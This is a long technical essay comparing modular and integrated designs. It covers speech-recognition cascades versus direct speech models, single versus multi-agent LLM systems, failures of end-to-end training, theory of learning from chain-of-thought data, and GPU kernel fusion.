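Suppose the first part is right with probability p = 0.9, and the second part is right with probability a = 0.95 when the first is right and b when the first is wrong. If the second part never recovers from the first part's errors (b = 0), the chain succeeds 85.5% of the time. If it recovers from half of them (b = 0.5), the chain succeeds 90.5% of the time. How much an early error matters depends mostly on b, which varies a great deal from task to task.

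*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* tests the same language model on transcripts from two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper, one about six times the size of the other. On five classification tasks, from sorting news stories to detecting sarcasm, using the smaller recogniser lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. A few words are enough to tell whether a story is about sport. On open-ended trivia questions, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, possibly because a trivia question often depends on one name.

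Some speech recognition errors can't be corrected later. In one question about a "mountie", both a cascade and a direct speech model mistook the word for "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York City instead of Toronto. Recognition errors also matter when judging whether a film review is positive, because losing a single "not" can reverse the answer. On that task, 66% of the errors that this direct model shared with its cascade involved a faulty transcript. On news stories, the transcript was correct in 81% of the shared errors, so better speech recognition wouldn't have prevented those.

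### Translating speech

The broadest recent comparison, *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), tested 22 systems on 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs. Twelve were cascades of a speech recogniser and a language model. Six were *speech language models*, which are language models with an added component that lets them take in sound directly. The other four were older speech models without a large language model. An automatic measure scored each translation out of 100 without comparing it to a human translation. When two systems differ by two points, human judges agree with the ranking about 90% of the time.

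The cascades were the most consistent. On clean, read sentences translated out of English, the best cascade scored 93.6. Two speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, scored slightly higher (94.7 and 94.4), but the other four scored between 71.0 and 82.2. A researcher who tested only one direct model could have found it slightly better than the best cascade or much worse.

Cascades are strong partly because a builder can pick the best language model available. The speech model OWSM scored 51.7 on these sentences when it translated them directly. When OWSM only transcribed them and the language model Aya translated the transcripts, the pair scored 91.8. OWSM's transcripts were evidently good enough, and its weakness was translation.

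The opposite happened on a harder benchmark made of noisy YouTube clips. Cascades that began with the recogniser Seamless scored between 35.8 and 36.6 across four language models, while those that began with Whisper scored between 63.9 and 66.2 with the same four. Once Seamless had lost the content of the clips, changing the language model made almost no difference, as one would expect from the data processing inequality.

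These comparisons mix the effect of the boundary with differences between language models, so Papi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Omni with cascades built on its language model, Qwen3. Qwen3-Omni beat the cascade with Whisper on all seven general tests, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. But Whisper wasn't always the best recogniser. With the best recogniser for each test, the cascade was slightly ahead on two tests, and Qwen3-Omni never led by more than 1.4 points. Choosing the recogniser after seeing the results favours the cascade, so Qwen3-Omni's real advantage is probably somewhere between these two results. Qwen3-Omni also had extra training to connect sound to the language model, so even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the boundary.

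Human evaluation gave similar results. Native speakers rated 60 items in each of eight language directions, and the average scores were 81.7 for a leading cascade, 80.4 for Voxtral and 78.3 for Seamless on its own. The cascade beat Voxtral in five directions and lost in three. Voxtral left something out ten times and the cascade six times, the opposite of what one would expect if cascades lose more information. The sample is small, though.

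Difficult recordings separated the designs more clearly:

- *Long recordings* favoured cascades. Several lost almost nothing when they translated whole talks instead of single sentences, while two of the speech language models lost more than 90% of their score. Voxtral was an exception and coped well.
- *Emotional speech* also favoured cascades over every speech language model except Qwen3-Omni. This is surprising, since a transcript contains no tone of voice. But the measure judges only the written translation, so it probably gives little credit for conveying the speaker's feelings.
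- *Background noise* favoured the speech language models, all but one of which held up at least as well as the cascades. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that recognisers often invented text in noisy passages. The language model couldn't check this against the sound, so it translated the invention or made it worse.
- *Regional Mandarin* was also harder for cascades. They lost between 32% and 49% of their score when speakers switched from standard Mandarin to a regional variety, while Voxtral lost 18%.

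Speakers who mixed two languages in a sentence made less difference. Voxtral did best on the mixed-language tests, with Whisper-based cascades close behind.

### Delay

Papi and colleagues timed several systems on recordings of between 10 seconds and 10 minutes, and found that speed depended more on the choice of models than on the number of boundaries, even though a cascade's second model can't start until the first has produced something. The slowest systems, the direct model Qwen3-Omni and a cascade that used Aya, took 27 to 34 times as long as the older speech models. Voxtral was up to 33 times faster than these two, although it needed much more memory than a cascade with a smaller language model.

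These timings are for finished recordings. In a live conversation, the important measure is how soon the reply begins. A cascade can shorten that wait by processing the user's first words while the user is still talking.

### Questions, emotion and sarcasm

For answering questions and reading tone, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* is the more careful comparison, although one researcher did the work and most of the models are small. It tests four direct speech models, three of which have public weights and a matching cascade. It scores how often a model and its cascade give the same answer, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement.

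On sorting news stories, the direct model Ultravox had an agreement score of 0.93 with a matching cascade, one that used the same language model. Two cascades that differ only in their speech recogniser score between 0.93 and 0.98, so Ultravox was about as close to the cascade as another cascade would be. When Ultravox and the matching cascade were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement was 0.78 with the matching cascade but only 0.65 with one that used a different language model, which is why the comparison should use the same language model in both systems.

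The strongest cascade answered 79.3% of the commonsense questions correctly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only commercial model in the test, got 80.2%, and the three public direct models got between 61% and 71%. The cascade's language model was newer than some of those inside the public direct models, so part of its lead over them is due to the newer language model rather than the boundary between parts.

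Only Gemini clearly beat the cascade on tone, where direct models should have the advantage, and it did so only on sarcasm. It identified sarcasm in television clips 68.1% of the time, against 60.0% for the cascade. On recognising emotions in dialogue from *Friends*, Gemini and the cascade both scored about 52%, and the three public models scored between 30% and 44%. The cascade had no access to tone, so a good deal of the emotion in the dialogue must be in the words.

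The paper also found that Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio still had information about the loudness and pitch of the voice in their final layers. Erasing it lowered Ultravox's scores on emotion and sarcasm by only three or four percentage points, so the model made little use of information that a transcript would have omitted. Qwen2-Audio's emotion score fell 18 points, but it fell even more when the researcher erased random information, so that result is hard to interpret. Removing a boundary makes more information available to the later stages, but training still has to reward the model for using it.

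The two studies disagree about noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that cascades held up better. With background babble as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points across three classification tasks, while direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of them. At judging film reviews, Gemini went from two points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind. In the translation study, direct models held up better. The tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since a translation needs nearly every word and a topic label needs only a few. But the studies also used different models, and the noise tests in the first relied on synthetic voices. Builders who expect noise will therefore have to test both designs on their own task.

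Together, the results still favour cascades for long recordings, for tasks that depend only on the words, and wherever the best language model works only with text. Cascades also produce a transcript that people can inspect. The best direct models have caught up on ordinary translation, and do slightly better when the recogniser is likely to fail or when the answer depends on tone. Neither study includes the newest commercial voice models, such as GPT‑Live, so the advantage of cascades may already be smaller than these figures suggest.

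### One agent or several

An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to what it finds. Developers can give a job to one agent or divide it among several that send each other messages. Each message is an interface between agents, and it is usually much shorter than the work it summarises.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to the choice between a single agent and a team. A single agent can use its full context, including its earlier reasoning, while a team passes along messages derived from that context. An ideal single agent therefore does at least as well as the team. The paper reports that single agents also do better in practice at *multi-hop reasoning*, where each step depends on the last, when both can use the same number of *tokens*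 (the word fragments that language models read and write) for thinking.

The inequality rules out an advantage for teams only if the single agent has all of C and uses it well. Three agents that read different sets of documents may report things that a single agent would never have had time to read. A single agent with a very long context may also overlook something that a short summary would have made obvious.

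Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested the question on six kinds of task, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *independent* agents that work alone, after which the system simply joins their outputs together
- *centralised* teams, where a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results
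- *decentralised* teams, whose members debate until they agree
- *hybrid* teams, which have a coordinator and also let members talk to each other.

All of them had the same prompts and tools, and the researchers matched the total amount of computation. The table gives the average success rates. Rates marked "about" come from rounded percentage changes.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
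|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

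Dividing the work substantially improved performance only in financial analysis, and performance on Minecraft crafting fell sharply with every kind of team. The small differences for software and command-line tasks mean little, because each model attempted only 20 problems of each kind.

The records of what the agents did explain the two extremes. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial task, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. None of them needed the others' results until the end,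 which makes the task nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Difficulty alone doesn't predict the outcome, because the two tasks have almost the same score on the paper's complexity scale.

Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination takes just as much effort. But the office tasks are an exception, since a single agent scores 62.9% and a decentralised team scores slightly higher. The term for this shrinking benefit in the paper's statistical model also stops being reliable once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. The statistical model correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back for testing, but those cases come from the same six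 sets, and its predictions of success rates are much worse on a new kind of task. The agents all ran on AI models from 2025 or earlier, so a single agent today would probably exceed 45% on more of these tasks.

### How errors spread between agents

The paper reports that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Across all six tasks, a single agent failed 53% of the time and independent teams 63%, or about 1.2 times as often. Centralised and decentralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. The amplification figure didn't help to predict success once the analysis accounted for the other measures of coordination.

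Agents sometimes forgot something they had already established, such as a name or a figure. Single agents did this in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, independent teams in 24%, and centralised teams in 8%. In a centralised team, the coordinator compares the reports before combining them, so each hand-off is also a chance to catch a mistake. Independent teams also divide the work, but they lack this check. Hybrid teams misunderstood messages or assigned tasks twice in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

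A coordinator can only work with what its workers report. When the researchers mixed strong and weak models on the web research task, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. Like the language models that followed Seamless, a strong coordinator couldn't make up for facts it never received.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on communication. A single agent in the study took about 7 turns per task, compared with 28 for a centralised team and 44 for a hybrid team. With a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four had little left for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in building web applications was lowest with a larger team of about eight. But total token use kept rising with team size, so smaller teams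 used fewer tokens overall, and the per-agent figure doesn't measure the quality of the result.

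## Training all the parts together

In most of the systems above, the builders finished training each part before connecting it to the next. End-to-end training instead adjusts every part to reduce the error in the final output, so it also determines what the parts pass to one another. This means no part is trained to capture details that don't affect the result. But the final error may contain very little information about how an early part should change, sometimes so little that no part of the system learns.

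### How the final error reaches an early part

Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery times with a two-part model. The first part multiplies the route's length on a map in centimetres, x, by w to get a distance in kilometres, z. The second part multiplies z by v, in minutes per kilometre, to get the predicted time, y. Training can adjust both *weights*, w and v.

One route is 2 cm long. With w = 1 and v = 3, the system predicts 6 minutes, but the trip took t = 4 minutes. Let the error be E = ½(y − t)². The *chain rule* of calculus gives the effect of w on E by multiplying the effects along the way:

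∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂w = (y − t) · v · x = 2 · 3 · 2 = 12.

For v, the product is shorter: (y − t) · z = 2 · 2 = 4. These two numbers form the *gradient*. *Gradient descent* moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, w falls to 0.88 and v to 2.96, and the prediction improves from 6 minutes to about 5.2. Large neural networks learn the same way, with a longer product for each weight.

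The gradient for w contains v, so the update to the first part depends on the current state of the second. If v is close to zero, w barely moves. If v has the wrong sign, which can easily happen when training starts from random weights, w moves away from its correct value.

The final error also depends only on the product of w and v. If the map's scale really is 1 km per centimetre, the first part was already right and only v needed to change, to 2. But gradient descent changes both, and with small steps it settles at about 0.69 km per centimetre and 2.91 minutes per kilometre. The system then predicts the right time but calculates the wrong distance. The full Bayesian model of HPV and cancer distorted its infection rates in much the same way. Working out which part is responsible for an error is the *credit assignment* problem. It can be solved here by *intermediate supervision*, which uses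 training data that also include the correct results of inner steps. If the firm also trains the first part on the true distance, 2 km, the system ends up with w = 1 and v = 2.

### How a better part can make a worse system

Now suppose the firm trains the first part separately, to reduce an error L of its own. A small step of size η changes the final error by approximately

−η · (∂E/∂w) · (∂L/∂w),

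summed over all the weights in that part. The final error falls if this sum is negative and rises if it is positive. Improving the part therefore helps only when its own target and the final target call for similar changes.

A part's own target can conflict with the system's goal because it measures the wrong things. For example, a speech recogniser might get 10% of words wrong in spoken film reviews, but reverse the meaning of only 2% of reviews by losing a decisive "not". A new version might get only 6% of words wrong, but lose the "not" in 6% of reviews. The new version is better by the usual measure of speech recognition, yet it reverses the meaning of three times as many reviews. End-to-end training would have weighted each lost word by its effect on the final answer.

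A conflict can also arise because a later part has adapted to an earlier one's mistakes. Say the courier's first part ignores bends and reports 9 km for every 10 km of road, and the second part has learned from these reports that 9 km takes 20 minutes. If an engineer corrects the distance to 10 km, the predicted time rises from the correct 20 minutes to 22.2. Refitting the minutes per kilometre would solve this, but refitting wouldn't help with the film reviews, because the word is missing from the transcript.

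### Where joint training helps and where it hurts

Glasmachers (2017) recounts in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that the current era of deep learning began with researchers training networks one layer at a time, often by having each layer reconstruct its own input. Researchers now widely consider this method obsolete. It usually did worse than training the whole network on the final labels, because the early layers were trained without them.

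Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, measured the effect of joint training on *ensembles*, groups of networks that do the same job and whose outputs the system averages. They trained each ensemble on a mixture of two errors,

λ · (error of the averaged output) + (1 − λ) · (average error of the members).

At λ = 0 each network learns independently, and at λ = 1 training is fully end-to-end. The same formula can be written as the networks' average error minus λ times a measure of how much they disagree, so a higher λ rewards disagreement more.

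This helps when each network is too small to do the job alone. One ensemble of 256 networks, each with four hidden units, sorted pictures of clothing into ten kinds. When the networks were trained independently, the ensemble got 16.3% of the pictures wrong. At λ = 0.95 it got 10.3% wrong, almost as good as the 10.2% for a single large network with the same number of weights.

The result reversed with larger networks. The next table shows the error rates, in percent, of ensembles of DenseNets, a much more powerful type of image network, on photographs in 100 categories.

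| Ensemble | Independent (λ = 0) | Halfway (λ = 0.5) | End-to-end (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 smaller networks | 25.0 | 23.5 | 29.6 |
| 8 medium networks | 19.9 | 20.0 | 25.7 |
| 4 larger networks | 17.8 | 18.8 | 22.1 |

In the end-to-end ensembles of DenseNets, one network came to dominate while the others performed badly. Once one network fits the training images closely, the averaged output has little error left, so the others receive almost no gradient and stay near their random starting weights. The network that was ahead after three passes through the data always ended up dominating, so builders can spot the problem early. With λ slightly below 1, the ensemble of tiny networks also stayed accurate when some of its members were switched off, while the end-to-end version didn't.

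The experiment shows that training everything on the final error alone can be worse than training on a mixture, even when only the final error matters. These networks work side by side, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a chain.

### The line experiment

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah tested a chain of two easy steps. Each picture is a 28-by-28 grid of black or white pixels showing one straight line at a random position, length and angle. Its label is +1 if the line slopes up and −1 if it slopes down. The system sees k pictures at once and must give the product of their labels, which is +1 if the number of downward lines is even and −1 if it is odd. An image network turns each picture into a score, and a second network turns the k scores into an answer.

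They trained one version end to end, on the final answer alone, and another on the final answer and the label of each picture. With one or two pictures, both versions learned the task. With three or more, the end-to-end version failed completely, even after 20,000 training steps. The version trained with picture labels quickly reached a good solution for every number of pictures they tried, up to four, with only 2,500 training steps.

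The task is hard to learn from final answers because partial progress hardly shows. Someone who knows the slopes of two lines out of three can still only guess the product. To see how fast the signal fades, suppose the second network already multiplies perfectly and the image network is right 55% of the time. Put its accuracy on a scale, ρ, where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, so that ρ = 0.1. On the same scale, the accuracy of the final answer is ρᵏ. If the image network improves by a small amount h, the final answer improves by

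k · ρᵏ⁻¹ · h.

That is h for one picture, 0.2h for two, 0.03h for three and 0.004h for four. Individual examples are noisy, and averaging n of them reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so seeing the improvement equally clearly takes about 25 times as many examples with two pictures as with one, 1,100 times as many with three, and 62,500 times as many with four. With a label for each picture, the improvement is h however many pictures there are. The real system was worse off than this because its second network also started from random weights.

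Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors generalize this argument by comparing the gradients that each possible rule would produce at the network's current weights. If these gradients are nearly the same, following the gradient can't single out the right rule. In their simplest example, the network must decide whether an unknown subset of d bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the variance among their gradients is at most 1/2ᵈ times a factor that depends on the network. At d = 30, 1/2ᵈ is about one in a billion, and at around that size their network did no better than guessing. For a simplified version of the line task, they prove that the variance shrinks exponentially with the number of pictures.

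Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the signal and the noise in the gradients at the start of training. With three or more pictures, the signal was so weak that the noise, including the computer's rounding errors, could hide it completely. A deeper or wider network wouldn't necessarily help, since the proof applies to any design. Researchers had blamed the failure of an earlier, similar experiment on *local minima*, settings where any small change makes the error worse although a much better setting exists elsewhere. If that were the cause, a better starting point or a way to escape the minimum might help.

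Odd-or-even tasks are an extreme case. The danger is greatest when the result is right only if every inner step is right. In speech translation, by contrast, each extra word the recogniser gets right usually improves the translation a little, so the final error gives a useful training signal from the start.

### Modules that learn alone but not together

In the line experiment, the end-to-end version had less information than the version it was compared with. Glasmachers showed that joint training can fail even when the parts are trivial and the final answer contains all the information needed to train them.

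His basic module receives one of ten symbols, passes it through four hidden units, and has to output the same symbol. It has only 94 weights and learns easily. He then stacked several modules, so that each received the output of the one before, and trained the stack to copy its input. Each added module made training take roughly ten times as long. With five modules, eight of ten runs hadn't succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

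He also put these modules on top of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Without them, the network got about 99.3% of digits right. With one module, it got nearly 99% and needed more training. With two, only three runs in ten learned to tell all the digits apart, and with four, nothing in the system learned. When he started with well-trained image filters, training left them intact, but the four modules above them still didn't learn.

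In the courier example, the gradient for each weight is a product that includes the weights of later parts and depends on values from earlier parts. When all the weights are random, the gradient is close to random too. Each module learns without difficulty if the other modules are already trained and fixed.

His last example is a robot that must plan five moves ahead on a small board. A *world model* predicts what each move will do, and an *action selector* uses those predictions to choose the moves. Training both together succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. The world model learned only about the places the robot visited, and the action selector relied on the world model to decide where to go. When he trained the world model first, on random moves, and then the action selector, both learned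 without trouble. The world model had its own target throughout, the observed result of each move, so inner labels alone don't guarantee success, and the order of training also matters.

Glasmachers admits that these tasks are "somewhat contrived" and says it is unclear whether real systems will run into the same limits. His copying modules also force everything through four units, without the shortcut connections that make very deep networks easier to train. He doesn't claim to have a general replacement for end-to-end training, and random moves would be inefficient for learning about a larger world.

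### Learning from answers or from whole chains

These experiments all used gradient descent, so they don't show whether final answers contain too little information or gradient descent uses it poorly. Learning theory addresses the first possibility by studying how many examples even the best method would need.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies rules that read a string of symbols and output the next one. Applying the rule T times, adding each new symbol to the string, produces a chain whose last symbol is the answer. Language models write text in the same way. The learner knows which family the rule belongs to, but not the rule itself. For some prompts, it sees either only the final answers or the whole chains, and in both cases it is tested only on the final answer.

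The standard measure of how rich a family is, its *VC dimension*, is the largest number of prompts for which the rules in the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a family with VC dimension d, getting at most a fraction ε of answers wrong, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, takes a number of examples proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

If the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension of the T-step rule. Joshi and colleagues, who introduced this framework in 2025, proved that this dimension grows at most in proportion to T. Hanneke and colleagues proved that almost any slower rate is possible for some family, including no growth at all. If the learner sees whole chains, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on T, as long as the one-step family has a finite VC dimension.

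One of their families of rules shows where the difference comes from. Each rule contains a secret, endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The rule outputs the next bit when given the beginning of that sequence, and outputs 0 when given anything else. Suppose the secret sequence starts with 100 zeros, and the prompts are strings of between 1 and 100 zeros. After 100 steps, the answers are the bits at positions 101 to 200, which can follow any pattern. Each final answer reveals only one of these 100 bits, so the learner needs to see an answer for nearly every prompt. A single chain from the longest prompt reveals all 100 bits.

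The number of final answers needed grows more slowly when fewer of the bits are free to vary. If only the positions that are square numbers can contain a 1, it grows roughly as the square root of T.

Long chains need no extra data here because one rule produces every step, and a training chain exposes a mistake at any of them. This holds even though a chain of 20 parts that are each 95% reliable works only about 36% of the time. Suppose the family has K rules, and a wrong rule produces a faulty chain on more than a fraction ε of prompts. The chance that none of n training chains reveals the fault is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, however long the chains are. About (log K + log(1/δ))/ε chains are therefore enough to eliminate every such rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

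The same calculation works for final answers, so for a fixed, finite family of rules, the amount of either kind of data needed stays within this limit however long the chain is. Training on final answers takes a lot of data when the number of possible rules grows with the length of the chain, as it does with the secret sequences.

### Later results on whole chains

Hanneke and his co-authors' bound for whole chains includes a factor that can be exponential in d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removes that factor. It shows that learning to reproduce entire chains, where one wrong symbol counts as failure, takes no more examples in the worst case than learning to predict a single symbol, up to a constant factor.

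Li's method isn't practical, because for every new prompt it builds an enormous graph of all the chains the family could generate. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gets the same rate for two-symbol alphabets with a much simpler method, which draws random samples from the training chains, finds a rule that fits each sample, and has the rules vote on every symbol. A single rule that fits the data may make an error somewhere in a long chain, and in the worst case avoiding this requires extra data in proportion to log T. But different rules tend to make errors at different steps, so the majority is usually right at each step.

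For chains of 10,000 steps and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 21 rules, and doubling the length adds only one more. All 21 have to run for each symbol, but the learner can later train a single rule to imitate their vote, using extra prompts that don't need written solutions. The method still assumes there is a procedure for finding a rule that fits the training chains, which may be hard.

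All these proofs assume that each prompt has only one correct chain. Real language models choose each word at random according to its probability, so a chain in the training data is only one sample of what the model might have written. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, extend the theory to this case and find that whole chains are less powerful. To predict the final symbol's probability to within ε after M steps, a learner with whole chains needs at most as many examples as are needed to learn single steps to within ε/M. The length of the chain can therefore matter again, even with complete data. Learning from final answers alone may require roughly M/ε times as many examples as learning from whole chains, and some families do require that many.

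They also study a more natural family, in which a weighted sum of the last d symbols determines the probability of the next one. With chains of d² steps, a learner needs about d/ε whole chains or d²/ε final answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 100, training on whole chains therefore takes about a hundredth as many examples. But each chain is 10,000 symbols long, so if someone has to write or check every symbol, whole chains take about 100 times as much work as final answers.

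The amount of computation may matter more than the amount of data. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that learning from whole chains is possible in time that grows as a power of the problem's size. They also prove that no method can learn this quickly from final answers alone if a common assumption in cryptography holds. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently find which bits determine an odd-or-even answer when some of the answers are wrong. In the odd-or-even task on which gradient descent failed in 2017, all the answers were correct, so ordinary algebra can find the right bits quickly. That failure was therefore a limit of gradient descent, not of every practical method. Doron-Arad and colleagues used ChatGPT to construct most of their proofs and checked them themselves, so independent confirmation would be especially valuable.

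### What an inner label is worth

A full chain of steps doesn't always contain much more information than the final answer. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure the value of intermediate steps by how well those steps distinguish the right rule from wrong ones. They illustrate such steps by asking whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger. A rule that always picks the first number would answer correctly, but it wouldn't produce the steps of writing 8.9 as 8.90 and comparing the digits.

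Suppose a wrong rule gives the wrong answer to 1% of questions. A learner who sees only answers needs 459 examples for a 99% chance of catching it. If the rule's inner steps are wrong on half the questions, seven examples with steps are enough. If its steps are wrong only when its answer is wrong, seeing the steps doesn't help, and the learner still needs 459. Altabaa and colleagues define the information per example as −log a, where a is the fraction of questions on which the wrong rule and the correct one agree on both the steps and the answer. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to this quantity for the wrong rule that is hardest to detect.

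Extra labels can't hurt an ideal learner, because it could ignore them. But actual training methods often penalise every wrong inner step, including steps that don't affect the answer. Doron-Arad and his co-authors describe a family of problems in which the first symbol of the chain is arbitrarily hard to predict and the last, which is the answer, is always 0. Someone who trains a system to reproduce the whole chain would spend most of the effort on the first symbol, which doesn't affect the answer.

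Inner labels can also be wrong, a case the theorems above don't cover. In the line task, suppose the labeller consistently mislabels 5% of the lines, perhaps the nearly vertical ones. An image network that learns these labels perfectly will also be wrong on 5% of lines, and the product of three will be wrong about 13.6% of the time. More data with the same mistakes won't help. But an image network that is 95% right is accurate enough to learn from final answers, because by the earlier formula their signal is about 80 times as strong as when the network was 55% right. A builder could use cheap, imperfect inner labels to get training started, then correct the remaining mistakes with final answers.

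Glasmachers suggests two other ways to supply the missing signal: starting from a vision network already trained on other images, or adding auxiliary targets for some of the parts while the whole system trains on the final error. The successful version of the line experiment did the second, training on the final answer and the slopes together. Training all the parts jointly can therefore still use inner labels. A language model that learns from written solutions also trains all its weights together, but it has a target at every word, so it isn't end-to-end in the strict sense of using only the final error.

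Training a model with a target at every step isn't always enough. Altabaa and colleagues cite evidence that language models trained to predict each next word can fail to learn simple planning tasks. During training, the model always sees the correct earlier steps, but in use it has to continue from steps it produced itself.

They also cite a result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie about *reinforcement learning*, where a system tries out actions and receives rewards. Judging only the outcome needs no more data than judging each step, if we ignore factors that are powers of the number of steps. This is compatible with the advantage of whole chains, because the result ignores growth in proportion to the number of steps. A builder could easily make up for such a factor with more final answers if a task has five steps, but with 10,000 steps it could make the project too expensive.

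## The running cost of layers in computers and machines

Even a boundary that loses no information adds overhead every time the system uses it. When one program sends a list of customers to another, it copies the list into a message, converts it to an agreed format, and waits for a reply. The receiving program converts the list back and checks that every date is valid, although the sender has already checked. The format may also include fields neither program uses, such as a second address for each customer. Similarly, in machines, a bolted joint adds weight, and a plug that fits many devices is larger than most of them need.

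### How much removing a boundary can save

If a share s of a system's running time goes on a boundary, removing the boundary leaves a share 1 − s. The system can therefore become at most

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. A boundary that takes 20% of the time limits the gain to 1.25 times, and one that takes 90% limits it to 10 times. If a merged design beats this limit, it must also have saved something that the measurement of s left out.

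Systems that run language models are a good example. They use GPUs, chips with a hundred or more small processors that work in parallel. Their software usually consists of many *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. In *Ada-MK*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that just starting the kernels can take 14.6% of the running time. Eliminating this startup time alone would make a model at most 1.17 times as fast. Their system merges the kernels and is up to 1.24 times as fast as TensorRT-LLM, a widely used alternative. The speedup can exceed 1.17 because merging kernels also reduces how often the GPU reads and writes memory, and the two figures may come from different set-ups.

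### Three operations in one pass

Those trips matter because a GPU can often do arithmetic much faster than it can move numbers to and from its main memory. Suppose a program doubles every number in a long list, adds 1 to each result, and replaces any negative results with 0. If each operation has its own kernel, all three kernels read every number from main memory and write the result back, which takes six transfers per number. A *fused* kernel needs only two transfers, because it reads each number once, does all three operations on the chip, and writes the final result once.

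If memory bandwidth limits the speed, the fused kernel is three times as fast. This matches the bound, since four of the six transfers exist only because of the boundaries, and 1/(1 − 4/6) = 3. For a billion numbers of two bytes each, fusing cuts the traffic from 12 GB to 4 GB. On Nvidia's H100, whose memory can move 3.35 terabytes per second, the transfers then take about 1.2 milliseconds instead of 3.6. Fusion helps much less when the arithmetic takes longer than the transfers, as it does when multiplying large matrices.

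Sometimes fusing operations requires changing the calculation. In a language model, the *attention* step scores how relevant each token is to every other token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' values. With N tokens, there are N² scores. Separate kernels write the table of scores, read it to calculate the weights, write the weights, and read them to take the average, which makes 4N² transfers, or 256 million for 8,000 tokens. The three inputs and the output together contain only about 4 million numbers, if each has 128 numbers per token.

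The attention weights are hard to fuse with the other steps because each one depends on the total for its whole row of scores. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, rearranges the calculation so that a program can use part of a row before it has the rest. It handles the scores in blocks small enough to stay on the chip, keeps running totals of the unscaled weights and of the values multiplied by them, and divides the second total by the first at the end. It never writes the table of scores to main memory, and its result is the same as the standard calculation's apart from rounding.

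### A whole model as one program

Some researchers have since merged all of a model's kernels into one, called a *megakernel*. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, did this for a small language model, Llama-1B, which was generating one text at a time. For each token, the GPU reads the model's 2.48 GB of weights, which takes an H100 about 740 microseconds. They estimate that the usual design has seven kernels in each of 16 layers, and that each kernel adds at least 5 microseconds of waiting, or 560 in total. By this estimate, waiting at the boundaries between kernels takes 43% of the time, and removing it could make the model at most 1.75 times as fast.

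At each boundary, the GPU takes time to start a kernel, processors that finish early wait for the slowest one, and the new kernel waits for its first weights to arrive. In the megakernel, a processor can load weights for the next operation while it finishes the current one. Spector and colleagues' megakernel used 78% of the H100's memory bandwidth, compared with at most 50% for two popular systems, vLLM and SGLang. It was over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang and almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM. The speedup over vLLM is above 1.75, so vLLM must lose more time at boundaries than estimated or be slower for other reasons too.

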